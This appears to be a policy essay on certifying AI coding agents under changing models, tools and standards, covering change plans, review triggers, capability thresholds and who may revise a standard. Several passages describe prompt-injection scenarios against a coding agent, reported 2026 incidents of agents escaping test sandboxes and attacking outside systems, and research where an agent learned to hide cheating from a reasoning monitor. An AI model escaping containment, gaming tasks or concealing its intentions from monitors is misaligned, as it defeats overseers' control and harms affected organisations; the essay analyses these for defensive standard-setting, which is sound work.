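Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers left a patient out of the test set if they had used any of that patient's data for training. They also checked that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

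Most makers have not used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 168 such devices in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a change plan, 15 of them in radiology. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December of that year, so these figures can't show whether the guidance increased demand. They also don't show how many updates were made or how the updated devices performed.

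A plan for the coding agent could allow the vendor to move to a newer model from the same supplier if the agent never leaks a dummy password during 3,000 attacks from a secret set. The vendor would send the results to the assessor and keep the old model in service until the new one passed. If the attacks were varied enough, 3,000 trials without a leak would give 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 0.1%. The vendor could then update the agent without waiting for an auditor.

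But advance approval is harder for an agent than for Fibresolve. Fibresolve answers one diagnostic question, and doctors can establish the right answer for each patient in the test. An agent's new language model may have an ability that nobody anticipated when writing the plan, such as finding a way out of the isolated environment, and the agreed tests might not cover it. The vendor also needs the supplier to keep the old model available until the new one passes. If the supplier retires it sooner, the vendor must either suspend the agent or run it without a valid certificate.

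### Certificates that depend on stated conditions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each certificate list the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way users reach the system, and define which changes are material. After a material change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. The proposal is meant for companies that develop the most capable AI systems, but the method also fits firms that build agents on top of those systems. (Two of the paper's many contributors work for AIUC.)

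The proposal depends on somebody noticing the change, so Brundage and colleagues base the timing of checks on how fast each element changes. The last column applies their scheme to the coding agent.

| How it changes | Elements | Check | On the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Governance, safety culture, incident response | In-depth review, for example once or twice a year | How the vendor decides whether to add a tool |
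| In separate events | Training runs, releases, incidents | Review after each event | A switch to a new model |
| Constantly | System behaviour, configuration, how people use it | Continuous automated monitoring | A nightly comparison of permissions with the certified list |

Brundage and colleagues say the interval between checks should probably reflect how much a change could affect risk, how uncertain the auditor is and how much assurance the audit is meant to provide, as well as how quickly the element changes. An element that changes slowly may still need frequent checks if a failure would be severe.

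Brundage and colleagues point to precedents in information security and in aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. But AI systems may change much more often, and changes in their behaviour can be subtle or gradual. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding what is material. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, such as a threshold for how large a change in capability should trigger recertification.

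That gap limits how much of the proposal can run automatically. Software can detect that a model's version number has changed, but not whether the new model is different enough to matter. If every new version number triggers a downgrade, certificates will carry flags most of the time and buyers will learn to ignore them. If the vendor decides which changes count, it has the same incentive as a developer under Common Criteria. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell their auditors about changes beforehand and auditors to avoid overreacting, which is sensible but doesn't settle how large a change should trigger a downgrade.

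Feng and colleagues propose a certificate whose conditions concern an agent's autonomy. It would state the highest of five levels at which the agent may operate. The levels are defined by the user's role, which is operator at the first level, then collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A coding agent that works alone but needs a person to accept its changes would be at the fourth level, with the user as approver. The vendor would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at that level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate.

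A change to the agent's specifications or its environment can invalidate the certificate, because it may create situations the tests didn't cover. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which adds situations where the agent might need approval. The vendor would then repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the update was minor. Feng and colleagues don't define a minor update and haven't tried the scheme in practice.

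Their method of measuring autonomy also makes the certificate sensitive to changes in the model. A tester first runs the agent without help from a user, then adds help in each round until the agent reaches a set pass mark. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability, but a better model may reach the pass mark with less help. A supplier's update could therefore move the coding agent from the third level to the fourth without any decision by its vendor.

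### Detecting unannounced changes

Levy and Berger focus on the monitoring that such conditions require. Whoever creates an agent registers its owner, purpose, dependencies and some examples of good results. Their system uses these to produce a "readiness contract", a list of observable conditions for treating the agent as fit for use. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the conditions could be that it can reach the documents, its searches return current material, its tools respond with the expected fields, its output has the right structure and it has a responsible owner. The system repeats the checks on a schedule and after relevant changes, and reports any failure to the owner. A failure in an important agent would go to an administrator and could restrict the agent's use until someone fixed the problem.

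They built a prototype auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios, after writing down the correct finding for each. In four, the evidence showed a fault: a missing document, a missing output field, a tool error and an agent without an owner. The auditor declared all four agents unready and recommended a remedy. In the other two, the evidence was insufficient, because nobody could verify how recent a source was or inspect a private configuration. The auditor reported this uncertainty instead of guessing.

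Six correct results out of six is a weak basis for a standard. Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers, so the scenarios were not a random sample of real problems. Even if they had been, an auditor that was right only 61% of the time would have a 5% chance of getting all six right. The prototype also worked from descriptions and records that people supplied, so the trial tested whether it could interpret evidence of a fault, not whether it could find one in a running agent. Levy and Berger say they have not measured detection rates or false alarms. They also note that an auditor built on a language model can itself degrade when the supplier updates that model.

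An agent can also be ready for use without being safe. A coding agent that gained access to a second repository would still pass a check that its tools respond and its output has the right format, and it might even work better than before. For a safety certificate, the list of dependencies is the most useful part of the proposal because it specifies what to compare with the certified version every night.

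### A change plan for the coding agent

The coding agent's change plan could use three responses to a change. If the change only needs recording, the vendor logs it, runs its own short tests, and lets the assessor examine the log at the next visit. If it needs a retest, the assessor's tests must be repeated before the certificate covers the new version. If it needs a reassessment, an auditor must also re-examine the requirements the change affects, including the vendor's reasoning and the design of the tests.

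| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | Record | Most edits concern style or workflow, and the certified limits on access stay in place |
| New model | Retest everything that depends on behaviour | The old results describe a different model, but the findings on passwords, network access and logs still apply |
| New tool that only reads | Retest, with attacks planted in what the tool returns | The tool gives outsiders another place to put malicious text |
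| Wider permission | Reassess | The old tests assumed limits that no longer exist |
| Removed filter | Reassess | A requirement has lost a control that the auditor relied on |

A new model may change the agent's behaviour more than anything else in the table, but it gets a lighter response than a wider permission because the existing tests can measure most of what a new model does. If the vendor instead gives the agent network access, the agent may behave exactly as before in every test, but those tests were designed for an agent that could not send anything out. Someone has to work out what could now go wrong before a new test result means much.

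Two entries need exceptions. An edit to an instruction that protects the user, such as "ask before running unfamiliar code", should lead to a retest. A new tool that can write, send or delete counts as a wider permission. A change of model also needs a limit on how much more capable the agent can become, because a much more capable agent could produce more changes than a person can properly review. The plan could require a reassessment if the agent's success rate on a fixed set of coding tasks rises by more than ten percentage points. That threshold is arbitrary, but a vendor can plan around it more easily than around a rule that covers any "material" change.

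A certificate can still hold after a filter is removed if a design such as CaMeL has made the filter redundant. The auditor can confirm this without repeating the whole audit.

Changes that only narrow permissions or add a safeguard should take effect at once and need only be recorded. This spares vendors the choice they faced under FIPS 140 between making a fix and keeping their certificate. If a vendor discovers that its supplier has already changed the model, the certificate should carry a flag until the retest is complete. A cautious buyer could limit the agent to read-only access in the meantime.

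### When small changes add up

Common Criteria treats a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is major. The parts of the coding agent's plan that only require changes to be recorded are the most vulnerable to minor changes adding up in this way.

Suppose the prompt tells the agent to ask before running unfamiliar code. In March the vendor adds that the agent should not interrupt users over routine steps. In June the vendor lists reproducing a reported bug as a routine step. Neither edit changes the original instruction, so the vendor records both. Together they may lead the agent to run, without asking, a script that a stranger attached to a bug report. The script could then tamper with the code the agent proposes.

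Reading each edit separately or comparing each version with the one before would probably not reveal this. Suppose the vendor edits the prompt twice a month and accepts an edit if it raises the success rate of planted attacks by no more than 0.2 percentage points. If each version is compared with the previous one, 24 edits could raise the rate from 0.1% to 4.9% within a year without breaking the rule. Comparing each version with the certified one instead would keep the rate from exceeding 0.3%. The developer's analysis under Common Criteria also starts from the certified version, and the US law on predicates uses the version before any planned changes.

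A tester can't reliably detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the attack success rate after each edit, because an 80% chance of telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 7,800 attacks on each version, by the usual formula for comparing two rates. If six edits in a quarter each add 0.2 points, the rate reaches 1.3%, and about 750 attacks on each version are enough. The plan should therefore let recorded edits accumulate for three months and then retest the current agent against the certified one. The vendor has to keep a working copy of the certified version or its test results, and the attacks have to include scripts as well as written instructions.

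Some combinations would escape this test too. In April, the vendor adds a tool that searches the customer's internal documents. The tool only reads, so the agent gets a retest, and it passes because no dummy password leaks. In July, the customer makes the project public, so anyone can see the changes the agent proposes. The vendor has changed nothing, and none of the five entries in the plan applies. Yet a stranger can now write a bug report that gets the agent to copy an internal document into a public proposal.

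The "rule of two" that Trout and colleagues cite would catch this case. In April the agent processed untrusted input and could read non-public data, which the rule allows. In July it also gained the ability to communicate externally. The plan should require the vendor to check the whole configuration against the rule after every change, including changes by the customer, and to request a reassessment if the agent has all three powers. The check takes a few minutes and doesn't require any attacks.

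Each annual audit certifies a new version of the agent, and the next year's changes are measured against that version. If the assessor only checked that the agent was about as good as last year's, it could get slightly worse every year and still pass. The pass mark at renewal therefore has to be a fixed rate. Fibresolve's updated version, for example, had to meet the original targets as well as match its predecessor.

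## What should cause a requirement to change, and when may it be loosened?

Requirements depend on assumptions about what agents can do, which attacks work and what safeguards cost, and these assumptions go out of date even if they were right at first. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, points out that a US agency's cost-benefit analysis of a rule can at best be right on the day the agency issues the rule. Scientific knowledge then grows and technology becomes cheaper, but agencies have reasons to leave old rules alone, including other priorities and pressure from the firms they regulate.

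The owner of a standard can decide in advance what will trigger a review of a requirement. A review could begin on a fixed date, when a measurement reaches a stated level, or after an event such as a new kind of attack. It could lead to a stricter requirement, a looser one, or no change.

### Planned adaptation

*Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) examines how often US regulators revisit old rules in light of new knowledge. It defines "planned adaptation" as cases where a regulator commits in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and systematically gathers new facts for the re-evaluation. Of the 32 federal initiatives it covers, mostly on health, safety and the environment, only five met this definition.

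Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them. Other agencies had changed rules without studying what the rules had achieved. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule.

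In the most developed of the five programmes, reviews are due at fixed intervals. Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six common air pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the research and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. EPA has missed the five-year deadlines and started several reviews only after lawsuits, but it has reviewed the limits for all six pollutants, tightening some and relaxing others.

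The reviews also changed what EPA measures. It first limited the total amount of particles in the air. Studies then linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, so EPA set a limit for particles under 10 micrometres and later one for particles under 2.5. Congress paid for ten years of research aimed at the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that prompting such research is a major advantage of a planned review, because few people will fund research on a question that officials consider closed. An agent standard could set a date to review the rule that a person must approve every change, and require someone to measure beforehand how many faults reviewers catch in changes of twenty lines and of several thousand.

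In aviation, accidents and near misses prompt safety changes instead. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate any civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. It can only make recommendations, but the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of the over 10,000 it has made. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics charged that officials had resisted the board's advice about the doors.

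In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide on the rule. Similarly, for an agent standard, one group could report what tests and incidents show while another decides on the text.

McCray and colleagues also suggest why planned adaptation is rare. Regulators find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon change, and they don't want to look inconsistent. Firms may prefer a poor but stable rule to one that changes. Interest has since spread to newer technologies, and IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a conference where participants discussed autonomous cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

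*Delegation Rights* expresses a similar idea as a formula for agents that act in a user's account:

K̄ₜ = K̄(Iₜ).

K̄ₜ is the highest expected risk that a certified agent may pose at time *t*. Iₜ is the information available by then, including known vulnerabilities, agent failures, new capabilities, compliance costs and third-party complaints. The paper recommends reviewing the limit regularly and updating it between reviews in response to events. It offers this as a possible design rather than deriving it from its economic model, and it doesn't specify how much a given piece of news should change the limit.

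Vendors can't plan for changes to a standard's requirements without knowing the rule for making them, so the standard's owner would have to publish at least part of that rule. For example, the owner could promise to review the credential requirement within two months if a new kind of bug report makes more than 5% of certified agents leak a dummy password.

### How often to revise

A simple model shows what the interval between scheduled revisions should depend on. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each revision costs *F*, which includes drafting the text, retraining auditors and the work vendors do to comply. A new version causes no harm from obsolescence at first, but the annual rate of harm then grows steadily by *a* each year. Over an interval of *T* years, the harm adds up to *aT*²/2, or *aT*/2 per year on average. The average annual cost is therefore

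*F*/*T* + *aT*/2.

More frequent revisions raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest when its derivative, −*F*/*T*² + *a*/2, is zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*F*/*a*).

If *F* is $6 million and *a* is $3 million, the best interval is two years. If *a* quadruples, it falls to one year.

| *a* | Interval | Cost of revisions per year | Harm per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
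| $3 million | 2 years (best) | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| $12 million | 2 years | $3 million | $12 million | $15 million |
| $12 million | 1 year (best) | $6 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| $12 million | 3 months | $24 million | $1.5 million | $25.5 million |

An interval half or twice the best length adds only 25% to the total, so the owner doesn't need precise estimates. Larger errors are expensive. With *a* at $12 million, a quarterly calendar like AIUC-1's costs more than twice the minimum. Quarterly revision would be the best choice if each revision cost only $375,000, or if harm grew 16 times as fast.

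The result also depends on whose costs the owner counts. Suppose the owner pays $500,000 of the $6 million, and vendors and auditors pay the rest. With *a* at $3 million, an owner who counted only its own $500,000 would revise about every seven months instead of every two years. An owner who ignored the harm to buyers would revise too rarely.

The model assumes that the whole text ages at one rate, but the requirements that go out of date fastest should have the earliest review dates. It also assumes that a revision removes all the harm at once, although certificates issued under the old text may stay valid for another year.

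Its most serious omission is sudden jumps. A new attack can work against most agents on the day someone publishes it. Suppose this happens just after a revision and adds $12 million a year in harm. Waiting two years for the next scheduled revision would allow $24 million in harm, while an extra revision that took effect immediately would cost $6 million. On these figures, an extra revision is worthwhile if the next scheduled one is more than six months away.

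### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. It also lists two disclosed events at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Google. The best-known case is an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had found a vulnerability in a security test's isolated environment, used it to escape and attacked the site.

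CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that a government-backed assessment the same month identified 19 instances, in 10 test runs, of agents acting autonomously in ways that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to attack an open-source project's software supply chain. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
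|---|---|
| 1 May | Cybersecurity agencies from five countries publish joint guidance on agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 4 August | The UK's NCSC issues a statement on the incidents |
| 20 August | The NCSC publishes interim advice on agents |
| 24 November | The NCSC publishes advice on attack tools that use agents |

OpenAI's report on the incident gives the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, and UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* gives the date of the NCSC's statement. In that statement, the NCSC warned that detecting incidents after the fact isn't enough. Practical advice followed five weeks after the disclosure, which is shorter than the three months between revisions of AIUC-1.

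The NCSC could respond quickly because it had already been researching agents. Much of the content of its response wasn't new. The joint guidance from May (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) had already called for strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight, and had recommended limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

Some of the August advice closely fits the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations shouldn't rely only on a model's built-in safeguards, and that an agent may discover weaknesses in the controls around it. Organisations should also be able to halt an agent immediately. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that if an agent contacts other organisations' systems, its operator should make the activity easy for them to trace.

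The NCSC's November advice responded to a surge in criminal use of tools such as ARTEX, in which teams of agents probe systems for weaknesses. A security firm had tracked 10,848 services running such tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The NCSC argued that the tools mostly exploit basic failings, such as leaked or default credentials and badly configured systems, so most of its advice was established precautions.

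After an incident, the owner of a standard should first find out whether an agent that met the current requirements would have caused the same harm. If a certified coding agent leaks a password because its vendor had quietly opened the network connection in violation of the standard, the standard needs more frequent checks rather than a new requirement. If the agent met every requirement and leaked the password anyway, the requirements or the tests need to change.

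Events can also draw attention away from problems that develop slowly. If reviewers gradually stop reading what a coding agent proposes, there may be no single incident to investigate. A rule written in haste after an incident can stay in force long after people understand what went wrong. The NCSC reduced this risk by calling its advice interim and announcing that formal guidance would replace it. A standard could go further and let an emergency requirement lapse after six months unless the owner confirms it through the normal procedure.

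Someone also has to report the event. According to TechRadar, the UK minister for AI expects the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to include AI protections, particularly rules on reporting and disclosing incidents. Until such rules exist, an agent standard can make certification conditional on reporting incidents and near misses.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which stricter safeguards are required. It allows a requirement to change without waiting for an incident or a set date. Developers of the most capable models use thresholds in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage severe risks. In December 2025, nine of the twelve published frameworks had them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

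OpenAI defines two capability levels that require safeguards. A model reaches "High" if its capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if its capabilities create a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. For biological and chemical weapons, a model at the High level could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training create a known threat, while one at the Critical level could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

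Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They therefore have to plan for the next tier before the model reaches it.

An agent standard could use the same method for human review. Suppose the current rule, that a person must approve each change, is adequate until coding agents can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. If the owner needs *L* months to prepare the next requirement and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, work should begin when the horizon reaches

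8 hours × 2^(−*L*/*d*).

With six months of preparation and a four-month doubling time, that is about 2.8 hours. This assumes steady growth, but a single much better model could still cross both levels at once.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models have clearly approached some of its thresholds, but that it often couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them. Its models pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a larger laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

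A developer also has a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold if crossing it would trigger expensive requirements. An outside tester would reduce this conflict of interest. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards when the evidence was unclear. An agent standard could make that the rule, so that a vendor who wants the lighter requirement has to show that its agent is below the threshold.

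### Following the best available practice

The threshold for revising a requirement can also be the share of products sold that already meet it. ENERGY STAR, the US label for energy-efficient products, helps buyers only if some products don't have it, so EPA considers stricter criteria for a type of product once about 35% of the units sold qualify. By law, manufacturers get 270 days' notice of a significant revision unless the government sets another period.

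The share of agents that should hold a certificate depends on what it is for. If it is meant to identify the safest agents, the standard's owner should consider stricter requirements when a third of agents have it. If it sets a minimum that every agent ought to meet, a high pass rate is a success and doesn't by itself justify a change.

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, bases future standards on the most efficient product on the market. Officials also allow for expected technical progress and exclude products that rely on unusual technology. Manufacturers then have several years to bring the average efficiency of the products they ship up to the target. Refrigerators became 55% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, while officials had expected 31%. But the official test understated how much electricity refrigerators used at home, and Japan revised it in 2006.

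Judging a company by its average works for electricity use because savings in one home offset waste in another. It wouldn't work for leaked credentials, because attackers can choose the weakest agent. Top Runner may also discourage the leading manufacturer from improving its product, since any improvement could raise its own future target. Competition limits this effect, because a rival may make the improvement first.

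Legislators can also refer to the best practice without defining it. Germany's Atomic Energy Act required precautions in line with "the state of science and technology", and in a case about a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, a lower court doubted that such an open phrase was constitutional. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld it in 1978, reasoning that fixed safety rules would hinder both technical development and the protection of people's rights, whereas an open phrase lets protection keep up with knowledge.

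The court distinguished three such phrases, which would lead to different questions about a coding agent.

| Phrase | What it requires | Question about the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | Does it filter incoming files as well as most others do? |
| State of technology | What the most advanced methods achieve | Should it use a design such as CaMeL, which separates data from control? |
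| State of science and technology | What current science considers necessary, even if nobody can build it yet | If no reliable defence exists, may the agent have passwords and network access at all? |

The most lenient phrase is the easiest to apply, but it always lags behind the technology, because practitioners need time to agree. The court held that under the strictest phrase, the authorities may not license the reactor if the necessary precautions aren't yet technically possible. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which combines wording from the two more lenient phrases.

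None of these phrases needs revision, but somebody still has to decide what they mean at a given time. In an agent standard, auditors could decide this using a dated list of accepted methods.

ENERGY STAR and Top Runner also depend on ranking products by a number that different laboratories can reproduce, and there is no such number for defences against malicious instructions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For most of them, the original tests had found attack success rates close to zero, so a ranking based on those tests would have been almost useless.

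Safeguards can also make an agent less useful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a test suite, while an undefended system completed 84%. Whether the extra security justifies completing fewer tasks depends on what the agent does, so no single ranking suits every customer.

Permissions are easier to rank. If two coding agents are identical except that one has only some of the other's permissions, the one with fewer permissions can't do any damage the other couldn't. Credential lifetimes and patching times can also be ranked. A market trigger could work for these. For example, the owner could require credentials to expire within 15 minutes once a third of certified agents already meet that limit without losing customers. For filters, the owner would have to rely on regular red-team attacks.

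### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Loosening a requirement is sometimes the right decision, for instance when the owner of a standard finds a better safeguard, learns that the risk is smaller than people feared, or concludes that compliance costs too much. EPA relaxed some air limits after scientific reviews, and NERC gave some power stations lighter duties because the stricter ones were driving station owners out of the business.

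Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can loosen its own commitments. The policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, not an assurance standard. The original version, from September 2023, relied on capability thresholds. If a model crossed one, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. The company also promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

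Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it dropped a promise that had implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The old version's commitment to protect future models from theft by governments is now a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

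Anthropic says it made the change because the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could easily provide some of the later safeguards. It cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, which describes the highest level of security for models as "currently not possible". Anthropic says that defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It also argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead.

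Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood its promise to pause as binding. The company hadn't corrected that impression, although a footnote in an earlier version allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, acknowledges that the policy could easily be read as a hard commitment, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it.

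Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive as they studied the change. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcome its plans to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining its decisions to go ahead. Some of these reports will also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. But the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it has to submit the reports for outside review only in narrow circumstances.

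Anthropic's main argument for the change was about falling behind competitors. It didn't claim that the risk had shrunk or that a better safeguard had replaced the old ones. The new policy therefore accepts more risk in some future situations in exchange for more disclosure, which lets outsiders see the risk but doesn't directly reduce it. The old promise was similar to the strictest of the German phrases, because the lack of a necessary safeguard would have been a reason to stop.

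The new version also no longer mentions cyber operations, which the old one had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation, but suggest that Anthropic may think cyber operations are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The incidents disclosed that summer don't disprove this, because none was a catastrophe. Still, if a company drops a risk because it believes the risk is small, readers need to see the evidence.

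The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, or about one every five weeks.

If no agent can yet meet a requirement, the owner of an agent standard could keep it in the text rather than remove it, mark it as not yet achievable, and have each certificate state that the agent doesn't meet it.

### When a safeguard loses its value

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read this text and raise an alarm if, for example, a coding agent plans to cheat. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a monitor on an agent that cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of certain kinds of cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, compared with 60% when it saw only the agent's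 actions.

They then trained an agent with a penalty whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This reduced cheating at first, but with enough training the agent learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning and continued to cheat, so the monitor became much less reliable. If a monitor that reads the reasoning became no better than one that sees only actions, it would miss 40% of the cheating instead of 5%.

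This was an experiment, and ordinary training might not have the same effect. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, at the scale it used then, had not materially reduced what monitors could detect. But that result applies only to the models OpenAI tested, and a vendor that builds on someone else's model usually can't see how the supplier trained the next one.

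Suppose a standard requires a monitor that reads the coding agent's reasoning. If the model changes, the monitor may stop flagging the behavior it is meant to catch, even though the vendor still complies. The requirement should therefore include a minimum detection rate. Testers would set tasks in which cheating is tempting, identify cheating from the agent's actions and results, and measure how often the monitor flagged it. If the rate falls below the minimum, the owner can stop counting the monitor as a safeguard, but should then require another safeguard or narrower permissions.

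### Evidence for loosening

Each reason for loosening a requirement calls for different evidence.

| Reason | Evidence | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| A better safeguard exists | The agent meets a fixed pass mark with the old safeguard switched off, against attackers who know the new design | A design such as CaMeL replaces the filter |
| The risk is smaller than expected | Incidents, near misses and blocked attacks from real use, with an upper bound on the remaining risk | The filter has stopped almost nothing that other safeguards would have missed |
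| Compliance costs too much | Costs from several vendors, an estimate of the added risk, and an expiry date | Small vendors may have a person review a sample of changes if the agent has no passwords or network access |
| The safeguard no longer works | Repeated tests that show a low detection rate, and a replacement that is already running | Tighter permissions replace a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning |

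A lack of incidents is weak evidence that a risk is small. If 200 certified agents run for a year without a serious leak, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance that an agent has one in a year. That bound applies only to agents with the safeguard, so it can't show what would happen if the safeguard were removed. Records of blocked attacks are more useful, because testers can replay the attacks with the safeguard switched off. The owner could also drop the requirement first for agents with few permissions and extend the change if nothing goes wrong.

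Whoever approves the change should have to state which reason applies. A vendor that finds a filter too expensive may prefer to argue that the filter is unnecessary, because that sounds better to customers. If the real reason is cost, the owner should disclose the added risk and let the exception lapse after a year unless someone justifies it again. Safeguards often become cheaper, but a vendor with a permanent exception has no reason to report a drop in price.

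## Who may change a standard, and how can that power be misused?

Even if a standard's owner has to give reasons for loosening a requirement, those reasons can be misleading. Buyers therefore also need to know who can object to a change and whether anyone can overrule the owner. The answers depend largely on what kind of organisation owns the standard.

### Four kinds of owner

A consensus body gives votes to the groups that a standard affects. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits such bodies. Its rules call for a balance of interests among the voters, at least 30 days of public comment on a draft, and a written answer to each objector. The voters must see any unresolved objection before their decision becomes final, and objectors can appeal. ANSI (2026) announced that one accredited body, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards,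 is working on a framework for risks unique to frontier AI.

Officials decide whether to change a public agency's standards. A US agency that writes binding rules normally has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones and wait 30 days before the final rule takes effect. A court can strike the rule down. Voluntary guidance, such as NIST's, doesn't have to go through this process, although NIST usually asks for comments.

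Members of an industry consortium vote on changes under their own by-laws. In the CA/Browser Forum, a change to the rules for website certificates needs at least seven days of discussion, seven days of voting and usually a 30-day patent review, for a usual minimum of 44 days. Some consortia also consult outsiders. DIACC's *Operating Procedures* (2025), the rules of a Canadian membership body for digital identity, give members and the public at least 30 calendar days to comment.

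A private company can change its own standard alone. AIUC takes advice from its consortium of security executives, which has over 100 members according to Mindgard, and it announces release dates in advance. But it doesn't appear to have committed to publishing drafts, holding a vote or answering objections.

| Owner | Who decides | Minimum notice of a draft | What an objector can do | Fastest ordinary change |
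|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus body accredited by ANSI | A balanced committee | 30 days | Demand a written answer, then appeal | Several months |
| Public agency writing binding rules | Officials | Often 30 to 60 days | Comment, then go to court | Usually a year or more |
| CA/Browser Forum | Issuers and browser makers | Seven days | Vote against, if a member | 44 days |
| AIUC | The company | None that it has promised | Complain, or choose another standard | A day, though it keeps to a quarterly schedule |

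### Packed meetings and helpful letters

A vote doesn't prevent misuse if one side can bring in more voters. In 1980, members of the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the model electrical code for the United States, voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit (piping for electric cables) in buildings. An expert panel had approved it. Before the vote, makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and attend, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to shield one of the steel companies from antitrust liability.

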